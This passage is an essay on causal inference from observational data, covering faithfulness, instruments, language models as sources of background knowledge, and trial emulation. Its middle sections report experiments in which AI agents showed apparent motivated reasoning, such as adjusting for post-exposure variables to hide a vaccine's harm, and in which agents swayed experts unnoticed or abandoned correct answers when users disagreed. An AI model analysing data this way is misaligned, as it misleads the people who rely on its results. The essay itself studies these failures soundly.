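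Suppose that after 1,000 nights a bold analyst guesses that sleep affects mood and that coffee's two effects nearly cancel. The guess is right, but it relies on links that nobody has detected. If the links stay undetected for long enough, an analyst whose method converges must return to the simpler graph. If the links are then detected, the bold analyst has to make every reversal that a patient colleague makes, in addition to the one already made. More generally, if a patient method needs at most *n* reversals to reach a theory, a method that jumps to it early can be forced to make *n* + 1. Choosing between theories at random doesn't improve the worst case.

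This argument covers only worst cases. In the example, the bold analyst never reverses a conclusion, while the patient one makes an embarrassing mistake. The theorem doesn't show that the simple graph is more likely to be true, and its supporters don't claim that it does.

In the simulations, at around 10,000 records, PC and FCI briefly returned the true arrow an extra time, then withdrew it. PC infers some independences from others instead of testing them all, and here it concluded too early because one test often missed a real dependence. The opposite arrow fitted the data just as well at that size, so Kelly and Mayo-Wilson count this as a fault, even though the arrow was correct. CPC avoided the fault because it checks for contradictory evidence.

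The statistician Cosma Shalizi finds some of the definitions behind these proofs less than compelling, especially those of "complexity" and "faster", though he treats these problems as solvable in his notebook *Occam's Razor*. The 2010 theorem also assumes that an effect, once detected, stays detected. In practice, when a correlation is near a test's detection threshold, the test can find it in one dataset and miss it in a slightly larger one.

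Genin's *Dissertation Abstract* describes a version for statistical data. It calls a method α-progressive if the chance of returning the true theory never falls by more than α as the sample grows. For typical problems, such methods exist for every α above zero, and all of them must follow a probabilistic form of Ockham's razor. Genin constructs them for causal graphs, though they don't distinguish between graphs that imply the same independences. The reversals above can still occur, because a method can return several false graphs without ever abandoning the true one. As it does, the direction of a single arrow may change from right to wrong and back again.

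### Doing without faithfulness

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson still assume faithfulness, which excludes exact cancellation. Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, drops this assumption and asks what a method must then give up, using an example with three yes-or-no variables.

| | Share of cases | of which Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1, Y = 1 | 10% | 50% |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | 40% | 75% |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 40% | 87.5% |
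| X = 0, Y = 0 | 10% | 0% |

Z equals 1 in 70% of cases whatever X is, so X and Z are statistically unrelated. Two worlds could produce this table. In one, X and Z are separate causes of Y. In the other, X affects both Y and Z, Y also affects Z, and the two routes from X to Z cancel. Setting Y to 0 for everyone would leave the share of cases with Z = 1 at 70% in the first world but lower it to 37.5% in the second.

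Passive data cannot distinguish these worlds, so any method that is right in one is wrong in the other. Assuming faithfulness means accepting error in the world with the cancellation. The usual defence, that cancelling worlds form a negligible set, doesn't explain this choice. Lin points out that one could instead choose to be right in this particular cancelling world and wrong in the other, which would also mean giving up only a negligible set of worlds.

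Lin responds with two requirements. First, the method must converge almost everywhere, which means that near any world there is a region of worlds with the same graph in which the method succeeds. Second, the convergence must be stable, which means that wherever the method converges, one sample size must be enough for all sufficiently similar worlds with the same graph.

Together, these requirements rule out success in any cancelling world. Suppose a method did converge in such a world, A. By the stability requirement, it would also converge in every world close to A that has A's graph. Some world B has the simpler graph, in which X and Z are separate causes, and produces data very close to A's. The method converges in B because it converges almost everywhere. But A's more complicated graph can also produce exactly B's data, through another cancellation, in a world C. Because the data are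 the same, the method returns the simpler graph in C too, which is wrong. This contradicts the stability requirement, since C is close to A and has A's graph.

Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, extend this to any fixed list of variables with finitely many values. They prove that some methods meet both requirements, and that all of these must fail wherever another graph accounts for every independence that the true graph does, plus others in the data. If the analyst also makes the testable assumption that *some* graph is faithful to the data, these methods can succeed in all the worlds where faithfulness holds and no others. Lin and Zhang conclude that analysts should proceed as if faithfulness held, without having to believe it.

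This is a better defence than calling cancellation a remarkable coincidence, but such a method would still converge on the wrong graph in a house with a perfectly tuned thermostat. An engineer who studies control systems might reasonably prefer a method that fails in other cases instead. The theorem also applies the Markov condition to the recorded variables alone, which excludes hidden confounders, so it does not cover the hospital's data, which lacked a column for severity.

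### Acting before the long run

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap objected in 1945 that a standard for the long run gives no guidance on what to conclude today. Lin replies that the long-run standard is connected to today's conclusions if we also require *stability*, meaning that once a method reaches the true conclusion, it never switches to another.

Suppose we want to know whether all ravens are black, and a non-black raven would eventually turn up if one existed. If a method answers "no" after ten black ravens and every later raven is also black, it must eventually switch to "yes" to converge. But the first white raven might appear just after the switch, in which case the method gave up a correct answer. A stable method therefore cannot answer "no" that early, so a requirement about the long run restricts what the method may conclude now.

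Fitzpatrick (2013) raises a stronger version of the objection in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*. People stake their lives on theories when they certify an aircraft or choose a site for a nuclear reactor. They need some confidence that the theory's next prediction will be right, and a guarantee that conclusions will be reversed as seldom as possible doesn't provide it. According to Fitzpatrick, Kelly replies that scientists should still believe the theories their methods select, because someone who never commits to a theory never converges on the truth. In *Realism, rhetoric, and reliability*, Kelly, Genin and Lin acknowledge a "familiar gap" between convergence and scientific argument.

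Lin's reply succeeds against foolish methods, but Fitzpatrick seems right about decisions. A doctor who applies the recommended rule to 1,000 nights of the app's data will conclude that extra sleep won't improve a patient's mood. The rule doesn't give the probability that this conclusion is wrong or a date by which the doctor will know. That may be tolerable if the next step is easy to undo or is an experiment that would test the conclusion, but it is a poor basis for approving a drug.

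### What an agent would have to keep

An agent that worked to this standard would have to issue each causal claim as a numbered version, with the dataset, the sample size and the missing links on which the claim depends. For the app, it might write, "Version 1, from 1,000 nights: mood affects sleep. This relies on coffee and mood being unrelated, and the data would probably miss a correlation below 0.06." A reader could then see what kind of discovery would overturn the claim.

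When new records or columns arrive, the agent should retest every claim that depends on a missing link they could reveal, and tell the people who used the old version. If it rechecked only claims about the new column, it would miss cases like the verdict on sleep and mood, which was reversed by adding a column for sunshine. The agent also has to make its tests stricter as the file grows, though slowly enough to keep detecting weaker links. A test that always runs at the 5% level will find false links in one file out of 20 however large the files become, so some verdicts would keep changing for no good reason.

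An agent should record why it retracts each conclusion. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which AI assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers after a user disagreed, or did worse after a user merely asked whether they were sure. A log of only the old and new verdicts can't show whether the agent changed its verdict because of new data, which may be a step toward the truth, or because a manager disliked the result, which is a needless reversal.

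The agent must also be able to leave a question open, which common software doesn't make easy. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* reviews four packages that infer the direction of a causal arrow from the shape of the noise. Two always return a direction. The other two report a p-value for each direction but leave users to decide whether to use these values as tests or just pick the direction with the larger one.

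The agent also cannot make the usual confidence interval reliable by adjusting the test that selects the graph. Zhao shows that, in a four-variable model, the interval covers the true effect too rarely at any significance level for the test.

A long run without retractions is only weak evidence that a claim has settled. An agent that reran the app's analysis at 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 records would probably report "direction unknown" each time, because the correlation needed to determine the direction would still be too small to detect reliably.

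## Fourth view: knowledge from outside the data, and whether an agent can supply it

In the coffee example, the search procedure needed about 10 million records to conclude that sleep affects mood, and that conclusion could still have been wrong because of a near-cancellation. Suppose the app had also recorded times, showing that people drank coffee during the day, slept that night and rated their mood the next day. Mood can't affect the sleep that came before it. If nothing is hidden, a regression of mood on sleep and coffee estimates the effect of sleep as 0.6, give or take 0.06, from only 1,000 nights.

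Most applied researchers rely on knowledge from outside the data. An economist or epidemiologist seldom starts with a table of unlabelled columns, because somebody usually knows what happened first, who decided on the treatment and by what rule. On this view, the 2003 theorem describes a situation that a good study avoids by picking a question for which outside knowledge can partly replace an experiment. Even the claim in Robins and Wasserman's 1999 paper, which has "impossibility" in its title, is limited to inference "without background knowledge".

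### An instrument in numbers

In the training example, 60% of the people who took the course were in work a year later, compared with 40% of the others. Suppose the employment office splits its clients evenly between two caseworkers by whether their birthday falls on an odd or even date. One caseworker recommends the course to almost everyone, and the other rarely mentions it.

| Caseworker | Clients who take the course | Clients in work a year later |
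|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 70% | 52% |
| Sceptic | 30% | 48% |

Birthdays have nothing to do with motivation, so the two groups of clients should be alike at the start. Out of every 100 clients, the enthusiast gets 40 more onto the course than the sceptic, and 4 more of the enthusiast's clients end up in work. If those 4 jobs came from the 40 extra places, the course raised employment among these people by 4/40, or 10 percentage points. That is half the difference in employment between those who took the course and those who didn't.

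The caseworker here is an *instrument*, something that shifts the supposed cause but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Writing Z for the instrument, X for the course and Y for being in work, the calculation is

effect = [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)] / [P(X = 1 | Z = 1) − P(X = 1 | Z = 0)].

Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist showed in 1994 that this number is the average effect on people whose choice depends on the instrument, provided that the instrument never pushes anyone the other way. Here these people make up 40% of clients. Another 30% would take the course whichever caseworker they saw, and 30% would refuse it, and the file doesn't show what the course does for either group. For all clients together, the effect could be anywhere from −18 to +42 points. That range is narrower than the −40 to +60 possible without the caseworker data, but it still includes zero.

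This reasoning depends on the *exclusion condition*, which requires the instrument to affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. Suppose the enthusiast also rewrites clients' CVs, and this alone gets another 4 in every 100 into work. Then the course does nothing, but the file is exactly the same. In 1995 Pearl derived an inequality that every valid instrument for yes-or-no variables must satisfy, so data can sometimes show that an instrument is invalid. This file satisfies the inequality whether or not anybody rewrites CVs, so someone has to ask at the office whether that happens.

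Small violations matter more when the instrument is weak. Uptake of the course differs by 40 points between these caseworkers' clients, so each point of direct influence the caseworkers have on employment shifts the estimate by 2.5 points. If uptake differed by only 5 points, each point of direct influence would shift the estimate by 20.

If the condition holds, the analyst regains something close to the experimenter's guarantee. The numerator and denominator are both ordinary associations, so the analyst can set a sample size in advance, as long as the instrument's strength doesn't fall below some fixed minimum. With 10,000 clients, the standard error in this example is about 2.5 points.

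Other designs also rely on outside knowledge. If the office offered the course only to people who had been out of work for at least 26 weeks, an analyst could compare people just below the cut-off with people just above it. This works only if nothing else relevant, such as the level of benefits, changes at 26 weeks, and the answer covers only people near that point.

Geneticists use inherited variants as instruments because which of a parent's two copies a child receives is nearly random. One variant, common in East Asia, slows the removal of acetaldehyde, a toxic product of alcohol. This makes drinking unpleasant, so carriers drink less. But the exclusion condition fails for cancer of the oesophagus, because acetaldehyde itself promotes the cancer and each drink does carriers more harm. A researcher needs to know some biochemistry to recognise this problem before using the variant as an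 instrument.

### Can a language model supply it?

Language models learn from text that includes biochemistry textbooks, benefit rules and the methods sections of many studies. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which affects the other. On a standard set of about 100 pairs, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time, better than any method that worked from the measurements. Other researchers ask a model for an entire causal graph, or use its answers as constraints in a search procedure.

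Matej Zečević and colleagues objected in the same year that such models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training text. The effect of altitude on temperature is in any geography textbook, and the benchmark had been public for years. (Hiding the variable names is one way to see how much depends on recall.)

It matters little if an agent supplies background knowledge from recall, since a colleague who says that altitude affects temperature is probably repeating a textbook too. The fact is useful if it's true and someone can trace it. But analysts most need outside knowledge about particulars that no textbook covers, such as what one caseworker does with clients' CVs.

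An agent that relies on recall can also count the same evidence twice. For decades, observational studies found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among people who didn't drink, perhaps partly because some people give up alcohol when they fall ill. A model trained on these studies may reproduce the claim that moderate drinking protects the heart. If an agent checks that claim against another set of health records with the same confounding, the records will appear to confirm it independently.

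It is safer for an agent to look for ways an assumption could fail. If it suggests that the enthusiast might be rewriting CVs, somebody can ring the office to check, and a wrong suggestion wastes only one phone call. If the agent can't think of a way the assumption could fail, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

Zheng and colleagues write that "fluency cannot create evidence". They propose that agents assist, algorithms discover and scientists judge, and they would let an agent's knowledge into the graph only if a person adopts it.

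They have built this rule into an online platform, causal-learn+, which keeps separate records of the agent's suggestions, the user's choices, the algorithm's settings and the resulting graph. Their example uses a personality questionnaire with 50 statements and nearly 20,000 respondents. The algorithm looks for hidden variables behind the answers, and one of these may resemble conscientiousness. The agent may offer that interpretation as a hypothesis, but it shouldn't adjust a statistical threshold to make the expected trait appear.

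The example illustrates the rule but does not test it against any alternative. Zheng and colleagues say that the graph agrees with existing psychology and that experts have validated it, but both checks also rely on background knowledge. The rule also depends on the person who approves each step exercising independent judgment, which is a strong assumption.

### Opposite conclusions from the same records

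Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested what agents do when they start with a belief about a question that the data do not settle. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration changes support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, they wrote two opposing *personas*, short paragraphs in the agent's instructions that state a position found in the literature.

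The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those working on the same question received the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. Nobody asked them for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. With 20 agents per persona, there were 160 reports.

For immigration, the team could compare the agents with 42 groups of human researchers who had analysed the same surveys. Both estimated how much support for welfare changes with each one-point rise in the share of immigrants. The estimates of pro- and anti-immigration researchers differed by 2.8 percentage points, while those of agents with opposing personas differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare attitudes, the two personas' estimates still differed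 by 0.8 points. Opposing personas also produced different estimates for the other three questions.

A separate reviewing agent found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the gaps above come only from those 137. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 reports, with three reviewers per report, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%).

That second figure slightly overstates the reviewers' approval. The average reviewer passed only 69% of the reports, and three reviewers who each passed 69% independently would produce a majority for 77%. Experts reported a serious fault in almost a third of their individual reviews, and they often disagreed about which reports had one. They also saw structured summaries, similar to what a published paper provides, and not the code or the 99 models that the agent had left out.

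In the logs, the two personas' first-round results were nearly identical. The gap widened as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next, and widened again when it picked its final model. Two agents found nearly the same small negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent treated it as possibly confounded by differences between countries and began adjusting for them. That adjustment is sensible, so a reviewer wouldn't object to it, but the agents made such corrections more readily when a result conflicted with their persona's views.

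Ordinary p-values don't account for this kind of search. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) considers an economist who asks a coding agent for the effect of the minimum wage on employment. Even if the agent describes its analysis accurately and runs it correctly, its p-value will generally be invalid, because the agent used the same data to choose the analysis and to run the test. An agent that tried 20 independent analyses of pure noise and reported the best would have a result significant at the 5% level 64% of the time. Choosing the analysis on one half of the records and testing on the other would make the p-value valid, but it wouldn't remove the confounding, which is present in both halves.

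Miao and colleagues propose a different measure, the *m-value*, where *m* stands for multiverse. It is the chance that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. They estimate it with Agentic Bootstrap, in which many agents analyse the data and log every plausible analysis they try. If 30 out of 1,000 logged analyses give an effect at least as large as the published one, the m-value is 0.03. Among the human analyses of immigration, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the range and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. If researchers had picked their analyses without regard to the result, we would expect about 5% and 1%.

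An m-value can reveal an unusual choice of analysis, but not an assumption that all the analyses share. If the winter log has no column for temperature, almost any analysis will find that heavy gas use coincides with frost, so the false claim that boilers cause frost would get an unremarkable m-value. The measure also depends on agents exploring the reasonable options fairly, and a single model may favour some options.

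Evidence on that last point is mixed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex used as wide a range of methods as human teams, and that Claude Code used a considerably wider one. A belief planted in the prompt left the distribution of estimates essentially unchanged, but it did change the agents' methods and, for one of the two, the final verdict. A reader who checked only the estimates would have missed that change in the verdict. Perhaps the belief affected the estimates less than in Miao and colleagues' experiment because their design gave every agent 100 models to choose from.

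### When only the name changes

A persona is a rather artificial way to give an agent a belief. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) used agents without personas and changed only what the data were supposed to be about. Four agents made 1,800 runs on synthetic data in medicine, elections and military forecasting. Before the runs, Yang measured the agents' beliefs by repeatedly asking them which of two claims was more likely.

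In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 health records and had to say whether an exposure causes cancer of the pharynx. The exposure's label was alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or X, while the numbers stayed the same. All four agents considered alcohol a likely cause and vaccination an unlikely one.

Yang built the first set of records so that the exposure did cause cancer. Adjusting for age and other traits from before the exposure gave the right answer, an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, where 1 means no association. The records also included follow-up visits and medication use from after the exposure, and adjusting for those hid part of the harm. Yang then built a second set of records in which the exposure was harmless and the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent's preferred analysis included this mistake.

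| Agent | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM made the mistake more often for the vaccine when the mistake hid harm, and more often for alcohol when it created the appearance of harm. An honest belief that follow-up visits play a different role for vaccines than for alcohol would not explain this reversal, because an agent with that belief would choose the same controls for vaccines in both sets of records. The reversal is weaker than the original effect, and for Claude it appears only in the last model the agent fitted, not in its final choice. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems fair.

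The agents also searched for longer after an unwelcome result. When the exposure was harmful, Claude ran about one more command after finding the correct model if the exposure was labelled alcohol, and between four and five more if it was labelled a vaccine. GPT-5.6 Sol, the main exception, often applied a fixed rule whatever the result, and its yes-or-no conclusions hardly changed with the label in medicine or military forecasting. In the election task, though, it too found manipulation more readily when the label was Venezuela than the United States.

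Clearer instructions helped, at least for GLM, the agent Yang tested them on. In the original task, GLM concluded that the exposure was harmful in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccine runs, a gap of 88 points. Telling it to estimate the total causal effect reduced the gap to 72 points. When the instructions also said that the visits and medication came after the exposure, the gap fell to 54 points. That addition should have made clear which variables to leave out, but fewer than half of the vaccine runs reached the right conclusion.

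### Whose judgment is it?

A person who checks the agent's choices could catch such mistakes. Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some speed to break the task into parts and examine the output.

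Expertise protected people less when neither option was wrong. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial from Anthropic with 50 practitioners of causal inference. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse passive data from a fictional farming cooperative, which wanted to know whether an advisory programme raised productivity by the 3–4% needed to justify expanding it.

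The analysts had four methodological decisions to make before giving a recommendation. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, they chose

- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare changes over time between farms in and outside the programme, or adjust for differences in their levels;
- whether the answer should cover only enrolled farms or the full membership;
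- whether to count each farm equally or weight farms by production.

Some of these choices change the question. If the programme raised yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs by 3%, yield per unit of cost would rise by only 1.9%. The programme would meet the board's threshold on yield per hectare but not on yield per unit of cost, and both figures would be correct. The choice of comparison instead depends on a causal assumption. Comparing changes over time assumes that enrolled farms would have followed the same trend as the rest without the programme, while adjusting levels assumes that farms with the same recorded traits would have had the same yields without it. Someone who knew why farmers had joined could say which assumption is more plausible.

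A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour in each decision. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts didn't know it was assigned. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had usually stated its view before the analyst took a position. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

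Afterwards, most participants could accurately recall what they had decided, and about half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This doesn't prove that they were deceiving themselves, since an analyst may hear a good argument, accept it and reasonably regard the conclusion as their own. But a reader of the justification couldn't tell that the agent's preference had come from a coin toss.

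The trial has some weaknesses. KIberblick notes that the team registered its analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, that the analysts were new to farming, and that the agent had explicit instructions to take sides. The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was 17 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). Still, the assignments for the four methodological decisions alone predicted 82% of the choices between expanding and ending the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common choice.

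Agents also favor some options when they aren't told to take a side. In a separate check, one such agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams used that model, their agreement would look like independent confirmation but would mostly reflect the model's tendency to make the same choices.

In the trial, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. This comparison yields only passive data, because the 11 people who worked without AI had chosen to do so, as another Chinese outlet, 新智元, reports in *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026). Whatever made them decline the agent may also have affected the quality of their work. The agent may well have prevented errors, but the random assignment of its preferences doesn't help to show that.

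### Knowledge that a reader can see

These experiments don't show that outside knowledge is harmful. Without it, the analyst of the training course is left with a range from −40 to +60 points. It can also be reasonable to draw different conclusions from the same numbers. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a vaccine causes a certain cancer and a 90% chance that alcohol does. In each case, the records are 20 times as likely if the exposure causes the cancer as if it doesn't. After seeing them, the analyst should put the probability at about 2% for the vaccine and 99% for alcohol.

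The belief can legitimately be used in that calculation, after the records have been analyzed. In Yang's experiment, it also affected the choice of controls, which changed the odds ratio. Readers who applied the same belief to the reported number would count it twice, and those who disagreed with it couldn't remove its effect. The agent should report the estimate first and separately give its reasons for doubting or trusting it.

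So the three studies are mainly evidence against relying on unstated knowledge, though they also give some reason to distrust agents as a source of knowledge. An agent's beliefs need not match those of the person who delegated the task, and GLM kept making the mistake even after its instructions made the timing clear. Asking the analyst afterwards isn't enough, because only 15% in the trial mentioned the agent. A useful record would have to be made during the work, with each assumption written down before anyone sees how it changes the answer. Turner suggests instructing the agent to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

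Yang's design also suggests an easy check. The analyst can give the agent the timing of every variable, replace the name of the exposure with X, and see whether the agent's choice of controls changes. A change would show that the name influenced the analysis, but not which choice was right, because the name may let the agent use real knowledge about the exposure.

No such check can confirm an exclusion condition. If an agent used the caseworkers as an instrument, it should report who established that the enthusiast doesn't also rewrite CVs, and how.

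## How often the worst case arises

The 2003 theorem concerns the worst case, and the four views depend on different guesses about how often it arises. Analysts who report only bounds expect serious confounding almost everywhere, while those who assume strong faithfulness have to expect near-cancellation to be very rare. Mathematicians have estimated how common near-cancellation is among randomly chosen models, and other researchers have measured confounding by using passive data to try to reproduce the results of randomised trials.

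### How much of the space nearly cancels

In *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) generated random causal graphs with linear effects and gave each arrow a strength drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They counted a model as a failure if it violated strong faithfulness at the threshold λ. With ten variables, each linked to two others on average, nearly every model failed at λ = 0.1, about 90% failed at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. By the earlier formula, a search over ten variables with λ = 0.01 needs about 820,000 records, and even with that many, the guarantee would hold for only about one in ten of these models.

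To see where such figures come from, suppose X affects Y directly with strength *a*, and also through Z, with strengths *b* and *c*. The two routes cancel if *a* = −*bc*. Since *a* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, it falls within λ of −*bc* with a probability of about λ, or 1% for λ = 0.01. As in the smoking example, the values that cancel exactly form a surface with no volume, but those that cancel to within the threshold λ form a slab with positive volume.

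A larger model has many more of these surfaces, because any two variables could be nearly independent when any set of the others is held fixed. The effect along a longer route is also a product of more strengths, which bends the surfaces and tends to increase their area. If a model has *m* separate ways to fail, each with probability λ, the share of failing models is roughly 1 − (1 − λ)^*m*.

Uhler and colleagues derive minimum shares of this form for three simple shapes. The first is a tree, where only one route connects any two variables. The second is a ring, where two routes do. In the third, one variable affects every variable in a middle group, and each of those affects one last variable.

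| Shape | Variables | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5 | 34% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Tree | 10 | 61% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Ring | 5 | 69% | 10% | 1.1% |
| Ring | 10 | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
| Parallel routes | 5 | 79% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Parallel routes | 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 64% |

A tree has nothing to cancel, so its models fail only because some arrows are weak. When Uhler and colleagues set a minimum strength for every arrow, failures became much rarer in trees and somewhat rarer in rings, but hardly changed in the third shape. Near-cancellation between strong effects is therefore mainly a problem in systems with many parallel routes. (A similar calculation in *Faithfulness and learning hypergraphs from discrete distributions* (2014) gives exact shares for some models whose variables take only a few values.)

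These percentages describe a mathematical space, not real systems. Failures are more common in practice if real effects cluster near zero, and rarer if they cluster near the extremes. The criterion is also strict, because a model fails if even one partial correlation among thousands is small, even if that would make only one arrow wrong. Spirtes and Zhang nevertheless accept, in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, that strong faithfulness may well be false in many fields. They also cite biological datasets for which experiments confirmed some of the effects that such searches had found.

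### Systems built to cancel

Choosing causal strengths at random leaves out the systems whose effects are most likely to cancel, those that evolution or engineers have tuned to hold something steady. Suppose an unheated house would be as cold as the air outside, each kilowatt-hour of heating warms it by 0.25 °C for the night, and the owner sets the thermostat to 20 °C.

| Outside | Heating | Inside |
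|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 80 kWh | 20 °C |
| 5 °C | 60 kWh | 20 °C |
| 10 °C | 40 kWh | 20 °C |

Apart from small random fluctuations, the indoor temperature is the same every night, so it isn't correlated with heating. Yet halving the heating on a freezing night would leave the house at 10 °C. Adjusting for the weather doesn't help, because nights with the same outdoor temperature all have the same heating, with no variation to learn from.

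Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller of this kind:

rate of change of O = k(R − P), and P = O + D.

In simulations of a thermostat with a fixed setting, heating and indoor temperature had a correlation of 0.002, and weather and indoor temperature 0.043, both indistinguishable from zero. Heating and weather had a correlation of −0.999, although the weather affects the heating only through the indoor temperature.

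A feedback controller restores cancellation when the strengths of the effects change. If the owner insulates the loft, for example, the strengths change, but the thermostat soon brings the house back to 20 °C. A common defence of faithfulness is that cancellation is unstable because any change in the strengths would upset it. This is true of the simple linear thermostat near the start of this discussion, but not of a feedback controller.

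Kennaway says control systems are common in living things and machines, but doesn't estimate how common. Health records and company logs certainly include data from some. Doctors adjust the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to keep a patient's clotting within a target range, and cloud software adds servers when traffic rises to keep response times steady. An agent that searched such data for correlations might conclude that neither the dose nor the extra servers had any effect. Variation in the target would help, since the correlation between heating and indoor temperature rose to 0.718 when Kennaway also let the target temperature vary.

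### Repeating drug trials with passive data

Confounding is easier to measure, at least for questions that a randomised trial has already answered. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. For each trial, the team wrote a protocol that copied the trial's patients, treatments and outcome as closely as the claims allowed, and registered the protocol before comparing outcomes. They then matched people who had started one drug with people who had started another, balancing the groups on more than 100 recorded characteristics.

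The correlation between the claims results and the trial results was 0.82, and 66% of the claims estimates fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval. Overestimates and underestimates almost balanced out on average, but the claims result for a single drug could easily be too high or too low by a factor of up to about 1.5.

The table gives hazard ratios for four of the trials. A hazard ratio compares how quickly the outcome occurs in two groups, and 1 means no difference.

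| Trial | Randomised result | Claims before matching | Claims after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ONTARGET | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| IMPACT | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Matching removed most of the bias in the claims study of LEADER but only about half of it in the claims study of SAVOR-TIMI. For SAVOR-TIMI, the team had to compare a new diabetes drug with much cheaper ones, and they expected patients on the new drug to differ in wealth from the others, which claims don't record. In the claims study of IMPACT, a trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, a helpful treatment looked harmful. But IMPACT required many patients to stop their existing treatment at the start, which the claims study couldn't copy, so the two studies may have measured different effects.

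The team later sorted the trials by how closely the claims data could copy their design. The correlation between trial and claims results was 0.93 for the 16 closest copies and 0.53 for the rest. *Design differences explain variation in results*, a reanalysis by Heyard and colleagues, attributes much of the disagreement to three features: treatment that began in hospital, existing treatment that patients had to stop, and effects that appeared late. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in design rather than from confounding. However, both analyses looked for explanations after the results were known, and ONTARGET counts as a close copy.

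The choice of trials also inflated the 0.82. The team picked trials whose patients, treatments, outcomes and main confounders appeared in the claims, and went ahead only if matching could balance the groups. The figure therefore reflects skilled analysts working on questions that suit the data, and an agent that tests arbitrary pairs of columns will probably do worse. For two trials, the team produced its estimates before the trial results were public. Both agreed by every measure, although one trial's interval, 0.59 to 2.79, was so wide that almost any result would have agreed with it.

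*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 106 comparisons of this kind from 49 studies, including most of those above. The correlation between passive and trial results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 comparisons in which the passive study most closely copied the trial. On average, the passive results were neither higher nor lower than the trial results, and in 83% of pairs the ratio of the two was between 0.70 and 1.43. That range is wide enough to include a drug that does nothing but appears to cut deaths by 30%.

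Almost all of these analysts could have looked up the trial's answer before they started, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. Some teams may have changed an analysis that disagreed with the trial, or never published it. Wang and colleagues mention an older review by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 questions for which the passive study came before the trial. Those passive studies made treatments look better at preventing death than the trials did, by a factor of about 1.31. However, they weren't designed to copy a trial, so their cruder designs may explain the gap as well as the analysts' not knowing the answer does.

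Bias that averages close to zero can still be large in individual comparisons. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which covers 29 earlier reviews, found a median ratio of 0.92 between passive and randomised results. But 43.2% of the comparisons showed what it classes as extreme differences, and in 17.6% the results differed significantly and were in opposite directions. In *Calibrating Observational Health Record Data Against a Randomized Trial*, the hazard ratio for death with a lung cancer drug was 0.49 in the trial and 0.95 in hospital records.

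### Advertising on Facebook

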